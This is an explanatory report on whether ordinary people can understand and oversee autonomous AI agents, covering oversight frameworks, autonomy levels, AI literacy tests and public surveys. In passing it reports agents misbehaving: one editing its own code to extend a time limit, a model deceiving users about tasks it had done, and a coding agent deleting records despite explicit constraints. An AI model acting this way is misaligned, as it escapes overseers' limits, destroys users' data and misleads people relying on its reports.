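# Public capacity to understand and oversee autonomous AI agents

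## What an AI agent does and what overseeing one requires

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out through other software, with limited human input. A chatbot can recommend a hotel, but the user still has to book it. An agent can book the room, pay for it and email the hotel about a late arrival. People who use agents therefore hand over some decisions as well as tasks, and regulators and researchers have begun to ask whether ordinary people can follow what agents do for them and to them. Human oversight is the usual term for watching, checking, stopping or reversing what an automated system does.

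Definitions of an AI agent differ in their details. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as any compound software system that includes at least one AI model, operates in some environment and takes actions there. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, emphasises how agents differ from older technology. It says an agent perceives its environment, decides and acts, whereas conventional automation follows predefined rules and a chatbot mostly generates responses.

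When the CMA published that paper in March 2026, consumers mainly encountered agents in narrow jobs such as customer service, or as shopping tools that searched, compared and started simple actions once the user confirmed. Personal agents have spread quickly since. OpenAI launched dots in September. Its *dots のご紹介* (2026) describes an always-on assistant with its own cloud computer and connections to more than 4,000 apps. By 2 December, dots had reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Meta promotes a free consumer agent, Muse, which it plans to fund by taking a cut of transactions, as Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Travel companies also have their own agents. Dent's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) describes one that books trips, concert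 tickets and restaurants.

### From a goal to a ticket

Suppose a woman in Chicago tells her agent to get her to her sister's wedding in Denver on Saturday for under $400. According to *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study from the research institute Data & Society (Passi and Singh, 2026), a large language model interprets the request and breaks it into steps, and an "action layer" then carries them out through browsers, accounts and other services. Passi and Singh call the space between what the user asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. They also distinguish delegating action from delegating discretion. Someone who starts a washing machine delegates only an action, while the wedding guest also delegates discretion because she lets the agent decide how to get her there.

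The user's goal can be ambiguous. "On Saturday" may or may not mean in time for a ceremony at noon, and $400 may or may not have to cover the return flight and a suitcase. The agent has to ask or guess, and current agents often guess badly. Visa had 22 of them shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Many agents misread the shopper's preferences or failed to ask the right questions, such as whether the television worked for gaming. Visa wants agents to pay with its cards, so it had little reason to understate their performance.

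The agent also makes its own judgements when it plans. If it ranks flights by price, it treats price as the most important factor, although the guest might happily pay $40 more to avoid a connection at five in the morning. A plan that leaves out the time of the ceremony could make her miss the wedding even if every later step runs correctly.

Then the agent starts work and meets obstacles. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. An agent that hits the ban could tell the user, switch to another airline at a worse hour, or look for a way around the ban. Passi and Singh describe a research agent that also looked for a way around a restriction, The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its testers had set a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to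 edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

Companies have built their firmest checks around payment. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes how, when an agent buys something through the wallet, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. A live demonstration that Mastercard, the travel-booking company Travelport and two partners announced on 12 November went further, with an agent searching for, booking, paying for and ticketing a real flight. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the user approved the exact booking and price, and the system would have blocked any payment that did not match. This protects the guest from paying for a flight she never approved, but not from paying for one she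 approved by mistake. If she approves a flight that lands two hours after the ceremony, the payment passes the check because it matches her approval.

The agent's last step is to report back to the user, and this report can also be wrong. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. A guest who relies on her agent's "all booked" message has no separate way to check it.

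These checks may also loosen. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). A Visa executive told Fortune that an agent booking travel would at first ask the user to confirm a particular ticket, but might later be allowed to "go spend up to $1,500 on any airline". The user would then approve a budget before the agent proposed any flight.

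### Three positions a person can be in

So far the guest is a user who delegates. She knows the goal because she set it, and she can usually look at the plan, ask the agent questions and change her instructions. To contest the result, she mostly has to undo it, by cancelling the ticket or disputing the charge with her card issuer. ChatGPT Wallet keeps existing card protections for eligible disputes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

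Now suppose the airline cancels her flight and she asks its customer-service agent for a refund. She is dealing with an organisation's agent. The airline, as deployer, chose the agent's goal and permissions, and she can see neither. If the agent refuses, she cannot tell from the conversation alone whether the reason is company policy, a limit on the agent's authority or an error. She can question the agent or ask for a human, and the CMA noted in March that businesses commonly let their agents pass cases to staff. Her dispute is still with the airline. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal.

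Finally, she claims the lost hotel night on her travel insurance, and the insurer's agent reads the file and refuses the claim. Here she is the subject of a decision. She gave the agent no instructions, never spoke to it and may not know it exists. She depends on what the insurer discloses to understand the refusal. She needs a reason specific enough to test if she is to question it, and a person with the authority to change the outcome if she is to contest it. The CMA warns that opaque decision-making makes it harder for consumers to understand, challenge or seek redress for unfair outcomes. A stop button would not help her, because the decision has already been made when she hears of it.

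### Four conditions, and why a stop button fails

A stop button achieves less than it seems to, even for the delegating user, who has the best view of the three. Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight needs knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. Knowledge means adequately understanding what the system can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means seeing and being able to interpret what it is doing, including its assumptions and intermediate steps. Control means being able to direct it, for example by limiting its access or requiring confirmation. Timely intervention means pausing or redirecting the agent, or reversing its actions, before errors compound.

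Even a stop button that works perfectly is useful only if the user knows what can go wrong and can see when it does. Suppose a wedding guest is watching her agent compare fares, with a button on the screen that would halt it at once. The agent is about to choose a flight that lands at two on Saturday afternoon, too late for the wedding. To stop it for the right reason, she must know that agents sometimes fail to ask about deadlines, and notice among the fares that hers has assumed any Saturday arrival will do. Unless the agent is set to wait for her approval before paying, she has only moments to do this before it buys a nonrefundable ticket.

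In the systems Passi and Singh studied, developers mostly offered intervention, and sometimes control, but neglected knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Marketing also emphasizes intervention and control. In its 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, OpenAI told users "you're always in control", explaining that the agent asked permission before consequential actions and that users could interrupt it at any point. The launch page for dots has a section headed with much the same promise.

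Passi and Singh's evidence comes from interviews and from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do routine lab tasks. It provides detailed cases but no failure rates. The people they studied were specialists whose job was to check agents and who had time set aside to do it. A traveller using an agent on her phone has less expertise and less time, so she probably faces a worse version of the same difficulty, though Passi and Singh did not observe such users.

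### Before, during and after the task

Oversight can happen at three moments, which Passi and Singh call steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing.

Steering happens before the agent starts. The guest could write that she must land by ten, that the budget includes a suitcase and that the agent should ask before paying. To do this, she has to foresee the mistakes the agent might make. The biologists argued over this problem when they wrote instructions for their agents. Short instructions left the agent to fill in the method, sometimes wrongly, while long ones required so much thinking in advance that there was little left to delegate.

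Passi and Singh also separate guidance, which tells an agent how to proceed, from configuration, which sets the boundaries it works within. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, retells the case of an entrepreneur who used a coding agent from the company Replit and wrote his key constraints in capital letters. Those constraints were still only guidance, and on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 executive records. A $400 limit in the guest's message is also guidance, but if the payment system enforces that limit, it will hold however the agent interprets her message.

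Monitoring happens while the agent works, and speed makes it difficult. Plans change mid-task, and many displays show what the software can easily output, such as a scrolling log, instead of the one fact that would reveal a failure. In the laboratory, where an agent had to classify the leg movements of walking flies, the lead researcher checked a simple plot of the left and right legs. The two lines alternate when a fly walks, so if they did not, something had already gone wrong. For the wedding guest, the equivalent might be the arrival time printed next to the time of the ceremony. Such cues still miss some errors. The fly plot would look plausible even if the agent's labels were off by a single video frame.

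Auditing takes place after the agent has acted. In another task, the agent had to average the movement of a group of flies, and its answer fell within the accepted range. The team discovered only by reviewing its procedure that it had used a single fly to represent the group, and that this fly happened to match the group's average. A flight receipt also shows the result without showing how the agent reached it, as it gives the price and route but omits the better flights the agent passed over. Many systems keep full records, but few people could use them. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. An agent's own explanation is shorter but less reliable, since it is often incomplete or wrong. Even a good audit may come after the deadline for a refund.

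### What each level of autonomy lets the user see

How much of this a user can do depends heavily on the product. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. They treat it as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still check with its user before every step. They name their five levels of autonomy after the user's role at each level.

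| Level and user's role | Who plans | What the user can see | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | The whole task, because the user runs it | Call on the agent, and approve anything it proposes |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent together | A shared plan, progress and drafts | Edit the work or take it over at any point |
| 3. Consultant | Mostly the agent | The plan, the work so far and the agent's questions | Comment, pause and request changes, often without a way to take over |
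| 4. Approver | The agent | The plan, for information only, and requests for approval | Approve or refuse, and set in advance what needs approval |
| 5. Observer | The agent | Activity logs | Use an emergency off-switch |

The user loses more in the step from consultant to approver than is apparent from the table. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that writes a research report. At level 3 the agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it has already picked a format and asks only for approval. Similarly, a level 3 agent might ask the wedding guest whether price or arrival time matters more, while a level 4 agent would ask her to confirm one particular flight. That prompt may not mention the alternatives, so she could easily approve the two o'clock landing without noticing that there was a trade-off between price and arrival time.

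ChatGPT Wallet puts its users at level 4 for payments. With a standing budget of $1,500, they would formally stay at level 4, since the agent would have to ask before spending more, but they would in effect be observers of any spending within the budget. At level 5 the off-switch is the only control, and Feng and colleagues leave open what kind of monitoring people would need to know when to use it.

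They developed their scale by reasoning about hypothetical scenarios and did not test it on users, so it describes what a design makes visible but provides little evidence of what people notice. Its labels are also easy to confuse with those of other scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reproduces a scale in which "consultant" and "collaborator" refer to the AI. British regulators use a third scale, which runs from "tool" to "autonomous actor", according to the law firm Ashurst.

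Feng and colleagues' five roles all belong to whoever made the request. If an agent refuses a traveller's insurance claim, the traveller has none of these roles. An employee at the insurer may be an approver or an observer, but no one there can explain more of the decision to her than that employee can see of the agent's work.

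## How AI literacy is tested and what the tests leave out

Knowledge is one of Passi and Singh's four conditions for oversight. Researchers already measure something close to it called AI literacy, the knowledge and skills a person needs to use and judge AI. Many of the tests draw on a definition that Duri Long and Brian Magerko published in 2020. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) quotes it as a set of competencies for critically evaluating AI technologies, communicating and collaborating with AI, and using AI "as a tool online, at home, and in the workplace".

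This definition describes someone who asks a system for something, receives it and judges its worth. "Collaborating" could stretch to cover supervising an agent, but the definition doesn't mention how much authority to give a system, when to stop it or how to undo what it has done. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) describes the fuller framework behind the definition, which sorts 17 competencies under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it. Someone could answer all five well, know that AI systems make mistakes, and still approve an agent's choice of a flight that arrives too late for the wedding they are attending.

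### Rating yourself

A self-report scale asks people to rate their own abilities. Carolus and Koch (2023) developed one, the Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS), with 300 German-speaking adults. It has 34 statements, and people rate themselves on each from 0 to 10. Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024) cut it to ten statements in *Meta AI literacy scale*. The short questionnaire, Koch and Carolus's *Meta-Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale* (2024), includes the statement "I can prevent an AI from influencing me in my decisions." A person who answers 9 may be unusually careful, or an AI may be influencing her without her noticing.

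SNAIL, the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy, works the same way. *Are they lit?* (Laupichler, 2024) describes the development of its 31 statements, which cover technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. The original sample of 415 adults took under six minutes on average to rate them. That speed is a large part of the appeal of self-report. It also makes such scales easy to use in population statistics, where readers can easily miss that the scores are self-reported. For example, German internet users scored 51 out of 100 in 2025 in bidt's *AI competence*, based on self-assessment.

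Researchers usually check a scale's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which normally falls between 0 and 1 and rises when people answer the items consistently. A common minimum is .70, and the AI literacy part of MAILS scored above .90 with its first 300 respondents. But a scale can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. If confident people rate themselves highly on every statement, alpha will be high whether or not they know anything about AI.

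Koch and colleagues found that people who used AI more in everyday life rated their AI literacy higher, with a correlation of .34. Using AI may have taught them about it, or it may only have made them more comfortable with it. Researchers need questions with right and wrong answers to find out which.

### Answering questions

GLAT, the test that Jin and colleagues built, has 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI. In one, an AI tool has summarised a research paper on screen time and children's attention, and the student has to choose the next step. The right answer is to check the summary against the paper. The wrong ones include asking the same tool for more detail and getting a second tool to write another summary. In a pilot with 200 students, 72% answered this question correctly. On another question, only 27% chose the correct answer, that a large language model produces text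 by predicting the next word from the words before it.

The finished test had an alpha of .80 among 355 students. Unlike most test developers, Jin and colleagues also checked whether scores predicted how well people worked with AI. They gave 83 students from health-related courses the test, a self-report scale about ChatGPT skills and a short test of chart reading. The students then interpreted charts of nurses' teamwork, first alone and then with a chatbot's help. Other things being equal, a student who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did about 0.22 standard deviations better with the chatbot. Self-rated skill did not predict performance, and its coefficient was slightly negative. The GLAT effect only just reached statistical significance, and chart reading was a better predictor. Still, this is some evidence that tested knowledge helps people, at least when the task is to question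 a chatbot and interpret its answers.

The AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS) was tested on a wider range of adults than GLAT, whose developers tested only students. To build it, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, collected questions from existing tests and online courses, added some of their own, tried 107 on 514 German-speaking adults and kept 51. Some are factual questions, such as "What is a 'prompt'?", while others describe a case and ask the person to apply what they know. The test's reliability (alpha) was .83. People with a university degree averaged about 31 correct answers, and people without one about 27. Age made no measurable difference, although the sample included few older people.

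The AICOS team has since produced a 12-question version, AICOS-S, and given it to 2,131 German-speaking adults. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports an alpha of .71 and a median score of 8 out of 12. The norms set the low and high cut points at 4 and 11, corresponding to the 15th and 85th percentiles. A person can use them to compare her score with those of other German speakers, but not to determine how many correct answers she would need before she could safely give an agent her bank card.

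Questions like these also go out of date. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, reused an older knowledge test in which the answer to one question assumed that people could unmask an AI by making ironic remarks. They dropped the question because language models now handle irony well. GLAT has a question about whether a language model can accurately summarise the latest financial trends. The expected answer depends on the model's knowledge stopping at a cutoff date, so a person whose assistant searches the web could reasonably disagree with it.

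### From sixteen scales to a larger toolkit

When Lintner searched the literature in June 2024, he found 16 AI literacy scales, of which 13 relied on self-report and three tested performance. The oldest dated from 2021, and independent studies had rechecked only three of the 16. Most had a sound internal structure, but nobody had estimated their measurement error. Nobody had examined their cross-cultural validity either (whether the same score indicates the same ability in different languages or countries), so a government could not rely on any of them to compare its citizens with another country's.

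More performance tests have appeared since. Besides GLAT and the two versions of AICOS, Verí describes a 26-question test that Klein-Avraham and colleagues developed with 800 internet users in Israel. It separates factual knowledge from epistemic knowledge, which is knowing how to judge whether a claim deserves belief. People who scored higher on epistemic knowledge trusted generative AI less. *Scenario‐Based AI Literacy Scale (SAILS)* (Chernikova, Vejvoda and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instrumental skill with AI from critical reflection about it.

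The largest international comparison of AI literacy will probably come from schools. The OECD and the European Commission have written an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary education (Liu and Levy, 2026, *Beyond Tool Adoption*), and the OECD plans to assess media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its international study of 15-year-olds. That assessment will not cover adults, who do most of the delegating to AI shopping and travel agents.

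### How closely self-ratings follow test scores

If self-ratings matched test scores, the choice of method would hardly matter. In September 2026 Verí pooled three studies that each gave participants both a self-report scale and a knowledge test and reported the correlation between the two. All three used MAILS for the self-ratings. Other studies may also qualify, since Verí had found more candidates but had not finished extracting their results.

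| Test compared with MAILS | People | Correlation (r) | Fisher z | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test for university students | 120 | .21 | .213 | 4% |
| AICOS | 514 | .04 | .040 | 19% |
| AICOS-S | 2,131 | .05 | .050 | 77% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that self-ratings and test scores rose together in an exact straight line, and a correlation of 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. Correlations are awkward to average directly because the sampling error of each one depends on its size as well as on the number of people. Verí therefore used the Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which makes the sampling variance depend almost entirely on the number of people, N, with a value of about 1/(N − 3). The transformation barely changes correlations as small as these. For example, .21 becomes .213.

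Next, each study gets a weight of 1/(v + τ²), where v is the study's sampling variance and τ² is an estimate of how much the true correlation differs from one study to another. That estimate is practically zero, so each weight is N − 3. The weighted average is (117 × .213 + 511 × .040 + 2,128 × .050) / 2,756, or .055, and it is still .055 when converted back into a correlation.

The 95% interval runs from −.047 to .156. It is wide because Verí used the Hartung-Knapp method, which accounts for the difficulty of estimating variation between studies from only three of them. The more usual calculation gives an interval of .018 to .092, which excludes zero. So people who rate themselves highly may know slightly more than others or no more at all, and even the top of the wider interval would be a weak relationship.

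The correlation of .055 between self-ratings and test scores means that the two share about 0.3% of their variation, which is the square of the correlation. When Markus and colleagues compared AICOS with 12 questions from other knowledge tests, the correlation was .58, or about 34% shared variation. Suppose someone had to guess which of two randomly chosen people would do better on a test. If scores follow a normal distribution, picking the person with the higher self-rating would be right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and about 70% when picking the person with the higher score on another knowledge test.

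The .58 is probably a little too high, since the 12 questions came from tests that had also supplied questions for AICOS. Measurement error cannot explain the weak link with self-ratings. With the published alphas of .83 for AICOS and .77 for short MAILS, the standard correction would raise the correlation only from .04 to .05.

The researchers have interpreted this relationship in two incompatible ways. Koch and colleagues reasoned that if MAILS measured literacy, its scores should correlate highly with scores on a knowledge test. Markus and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, predicted a weak correlation. They took the near-zero result as evidence that tested and perceived literacy were separate, and therefore that AICOS was valid. The second interpretation fits the data better, and it means that a high MAILS score is evidence of confidence and should not be reported as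 competence.

Verí's pooled figure has weaknesses. All three studies come from one research programme and used German-speaking adults. The largest reports a correlation of .05 with a p-value of .11, but with 2,131 people the p-value should be about .02. Verí could not resolve this discrepancy. Perhaps fewer people completed both measures. A p-value of .11 would fit a sample of roughly a thousand, which would make the pooled correlation about .06, so this error would change little. Excluding the study raises the estimate to .107, but the interval then runs from −.747 to .828, which is too wide to be useful.

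Zhang and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern among 288 teachers who completed both self-ratings and tests. They reported 12 correlations between parts of the two measures, ranging from .07 to .24. Verí averaged these to .146 but left them out of the main analysis because they compare different things, such as self-rated ethics with tested conceptual understanding. Including them raises the pooled figure to .079.

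Zhang and colleagues found groups of teachers who overestimated their AI literacy, groups who underestimated it and groups who judged it about right, so a weak correlation does not mean that everyone overrates themselves. Overestimation may be more common among beginners. Digital Scholarship's *AILIS 1.0* (2025) summarises a study in which library students did worse than library professionals on an AI literacy test but were more confident in their abilities. This was especially true of first-year students.

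Asking people what they usually do may also work better than asking them to rate their ability. Verí describes Lau and colleagues' 13-item scale of how critically people think when they use AI, including whether they verify its output. People with higher scores judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-powered tool.

If a company asked new users how confident they felt with AI and gave the confident ones a more independent agent, it would be sorting them almost at random with respect to their knowledge.

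### The skills that no test covers in full

A good knowledge test would sort users better, but it might still miss what they need to know. Verí divides competent use of AI into four domains. GLAT and AICOS mainly test the first, knowledge and use. The second, epistemic oversight, means checking an AI's claims, for instance by looking for their sources. The third, reliance calibration, means depending on a system about as much as it deserves. The fourth, operational control of tool-using agents, means deciding what an agent may do, noticing when its plan no longer fits, and recovering when it goes wrong.

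People can be strong in one domain of AI literacy and weak in another. A traveller might explain correctly how a language model works but still believe a false claim about baggage rules because it sounds authoritative. Another might check every claim but give her agent access to her whole email account when it needs only one booking reference.

Verí rated 20 instruments, or families of instruments, on how fully their content covered each domain. Seventeen had nothing on operational control, and one had a single item about customising an agent. The other two covered part of that domain: a set of measures for teamwork between people and agents in a game, and the workplace assessment by Bogart and colleagues. Verí found no validated test of individuals that covers the full combination of skills for supervising an agent.

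This finding is limited because the review covered 24 selected publications, its search ended on 17 August 2026, and Verí made the ratings without a second person to check them. The list of skills is also a proposal, based partly on interviews with 17 experienced software developers, and some of it suits them better than it suits most users. For example, someone buying a television probably doesn't need to keep several agents from overwriting one another's work, as a developer may. But choosing permissions, noticing that a plan has changed and checking an agent's claim to have finished matter for ordinary errands too.

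The study by Bogart and colleagues suggests that testing such skills may require a different kind of question. They trained US Navy personnel to work with robots and AI, then had a group of them compete in practical tasks. The trainees' scores on general AI literacy tests did not rise after the training and did not broadly predict their performance in the competition. Scores on a set of multiple-choice scenarios did correlate strongly with some of the other tasks. In one scenario, an AI model predicts landing-gear failures, but the engineers' reports used to check it contain vague entries such as "mechanical issue". The right answer is that inconsistent labels may prevent the model from learning useful patterns. Each cohort had only 13 trainees, and the scenarios followed the same themes as the training, which gave them an advantage. The result is a reason to try scenarios, but the study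 is far too small to settle which kind of test is better.

### What a question about supervising an agent might look like

Verí suggests scenarios in which one premise changes while the agent is working. A question about scope might begin after the wedding guest has approved a $380 flight that lands at ten in the morning. The flight sells out, and the agent offers another for $395 with the message "still within your budget", which is true but draws attention to the price. The test-taker could approve it, tell the agent to use its judgement, raise the budget, or withdraw the earlier approval and ask for flights that land before noon. The last answer is best because the earlier approval depended on an arrival time that no longer holds.

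A question about permissions could be shorter. A user wants to know whether she is free on three Saturdays a friend has suggested. Her agent asks whether it may view her calendar, view and edit it, view it and send emails, or have full access so it doesn't have to ask again. Viewing is enough, but a good question should include full access as an option because it is tempting to save time later.

Recovery is harder to test because the right move depends on what has already happened. Suppose an agent was supposed to cancel one of two hotel bookings but cancelled the wrong one, then apologised and offered to fix the problem. The test could show the agent's log, in which it has also emailed the hotel, and ask what to do first. Letting the agent carry on risks a second mistake. A better answer is to pause it, ask the hotel which bookings still exist, and then decide whether to restore the cancelled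 booking or make a new one. Verí describes the same choice in software work, where people sometimes keep repairing a corrupted session when they should go back to the last version known to work.

Before such questions can be scored, experts would have to agree on the best answers. Researchers would then have to show that people who choose those answers also supervise real agents better. A total score could hide a dangerous weakness, so Verí proposes testing a rule, similar to one used in driving tests, under which good general knowledge cannot make up for a serious error, such as letting an agent change files when the task only required reading them.

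Multiple-choice tests also give people a hint, because they can tell from the question that there is a decision to make. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge often predicts behaviour poorly and suggest adding practical tasks. Verí proposes having people work with a real agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no harm, and recording the permissions they grant, when they restart the agent and what they check before accepting that a job is done. In such a test, the wedding guest would see a fare and a button to approve it, with no prompt to check the arrival time.

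## What surveys show about public knowledge of AI agents

Pollsters running a national survey have to put a few short questions to thousands of people, so they don't have time to watch each person work with an agent in a sandbox. Most of their questions are about AI in general, such as whether people have heard of it, whether they use it and how well they think they understand it. Someone could answer "yes", "often" and "very well" and still not know what their agent may do on their behalf. Pollsters have only begun to ask about that, and the main surveys finished before OpenAI launched dots in September 2026.

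### Hearing of AI and using it

Almost everyone in the UK and the US has heard of AI. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 or over between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 97% were at least aware of it. Pew Research Center found a similar figure, 96%, among the 5,119 American adults it surveyed in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). But when Pew asked "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?", 48% answered "a little", which could mean a single news item.

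Some uses of AI that affect people directly are much less well known than others. In November 2024, NatCen ran a survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Of its 3,513 UK respondents, 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing, but only 18% had heard of AI in welfare benefit decisions (Say, 2025, *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) notes that systems for assessing benefit claims, loan repayment and cancer risk are already in use but get less public discussion.

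Estimates of how many people use generative AI depend heavily on how pollsters ask. DSIT found that 59% of UK adults had used it in the previous three months. A year earlier, in January 2025, a research firm surveyed 4,000 UK internet users for *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025), a report for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four UK regulators. When asked directly, 35% said they had used a generative AI tool. Another 15% then ticked a named product, such as ChatGPT, as one they had used. A further 25% had done neither but recognised the AI summaries that Google and Bing show above search results. The usage rate is therefore 35%, 50% or 75%, depending on which of these groups count as users.

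American surveys also give different figures. Pew found in February that 49% of adults ever use a chatbot. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of the 1,505 adults Elon University surveyed in May said they had used a large language model in the past week. Differences in wording and sampling probably account for much of the gap. Growth over three months is unlikely to explain it, since Elon's own figure took more than a year to rise from 52% to 65%.

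Agent use is even harder to measure. In the DSIT survey, 19% of adults said they had used a workplace AI system that can make decisions and take action on its own. In the Elon survey, 20% of language model users, and 36% of adults under 30, said they had built a custom AI agent. These figures look high. Some DSIT respondents may have counted ordinary scheduling software, and some Elon respondents may have counted a chatbot with saved instructions.

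The number is much lower when people are asked what they have let AI do. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, commissioned a survey of 5,026 bank customers in April 2026. *AI Consumer Research* shows that 769 of them used AI for a personal finance task such as budgeting, and that 14% of these users gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. That is about 2% of everyone surveyed, and some of them may have let the AI read their accounts without letting it act.

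### Claimed and tested understanding

Self-ratings of AI literacy barely track test scores, and the DRCF survey shows how this can distort estimates of what the public knows. In that survey, 52% of respondents said they could explain generative AI at least partly, and only 10% said they could do so in detail. Yet 71% picked the right definition from a list of four, which described AI that produces text, images or audio in response to prompts. Among people aged 55 and over, 42% said they could explain it and 72% chose correctly, slightly more than the 68% of people under 35. The gap between the share who said they could explain it and the share who chose correctly was also wider for women than for men. Surveys that rely on self-rating will therefore make older people and women look less informed than they are.

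The test was easy, though. One of the wrong definitions described AI that operates heavy machinery. The researchers had made the wrong answers more obviously wrong after a harder version confused people who knew more about AI. Someone guessing among the four definitions would be right a quarter of the time. A correct answer shows that a person can recognise what a chatbot does, but supervising an agent requires knowing much more.

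Technical words cause a different problem. In April 2026, YouGov found that 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, knew that "LLM" stands for large language model. "Agentic" is probably no more familiar. A survey that used the word would partly measure vocabulary, because a person may know what her shopping assistant can buy without knowing the term. DSIT and the FCA avoided this by describing the technology in ordinary language.

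People who avoid AI are not necessarily ignorant of it. Six in ten Americans who don't use chatbots cited lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use them. RAi UK, which surveyed 2,055 UK adults with King's College London in June 2026, likewise concluded that people do not reject AI simply because they lack skills.

### What people expect of AI that acts for them

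The FCA survey comes closest to asking about agents. Its research firm, Yonder, showed each person three versions of one of five hypothetical financial services. In the first version of the insurance example, the AI only reviews a customer's policies and suggests changes. In the second, it can renew or switch a policy if she approves each time. In the third, it renews, switches or adjusts her cover by itself, within rules she has set, and tells her afterwards. The second and third versions roughly match the approver and observer roles in Feng and colleagues' scale.

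Across all five services, 36% of people said they would definitely or probably use the first version, 30% the second and 20% the third. Insurance was the most popular (46%, 39% and 24%) and moving money between accounts the least (24%, 21% and 16%). For insurance, more people expected the advisory version to reduce mistakes than to increase them, by a margin of 25 percentage points. For the version that acts alone, more people expected an increase in mistakes than a reduction, by 11 points.

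So people understand in general terms that an AI acting alone carries more risk than one that gives advice. But Yonder showed them the versions in order of rising autonomy, which made the contrast hard to miss. A customer whose app offers to stop asking for approval gets no such comparison. The FCA also measured willingness rather than knowledge. It did not test whether people could tell which actions a permission would cover or would know how to withdraw it.

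Answers to marketing polls can vary widely with the wording. Gartner (2026) asked 322 American consumers about letting AI make purchase decisions, and at most 11% were willing, even for household supplies. *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (ConsumerAffairs, 2026) reports a poll of more than 2,000 people in which 69% would let AI buy something without asking them to approve the transaction. The two results need not conflict, because someone who has an agent reorder the same dishwasher tablets every month gives up approval of each purchase but has still decided what to buy. Neither poll is a good guide to how much authority people would give an agent that chooses for them.

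### Who people think would put things right

The FCA asked respondents what they could do if they took investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and something went wrong. The options were a right to have the firm consider a complaint fairly, a right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, or neither, which was the correct answer.

| | Correct | Don't know | Chose a protection that does not exist |
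|---|---|---|---|
| All consumers | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| People who have used AI | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| People who use AI for personal finance | 39% | 20% | 41% |

People who use AI for their finances are no more likely than others to know the answer, but they are less likely to admit they don't know and about twice as likely to believe they have a protection they lack. The survey can't show whether using AI causes this false confidence or whether people who assume they are protected are more willing to use AI.

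People who trust AI seem more likely to make the same mistake, and also more willing to let AI act for them. The FCA compared regular AI users who trust AI to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them with regular users who do not. Among those who trust it, 39% thought they would have a route to complain, against 18% of the others, and 51% said they would use AI that acts on its own, against 21%. Many participants in focus groups for the FCA's *The Mills Review* also assumed that safeguards were already in place. These findings all concern advice from a general-purpose chatbot, and the position could differ for an agent that a bank supplies.

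When the DRCF asked about responsibility, people placed it mainly on developers and the companies that make the tools available, and to a lesser extent on users. Yet few expected compensation when they imagined losing money through an AI error. In Pew's survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively.

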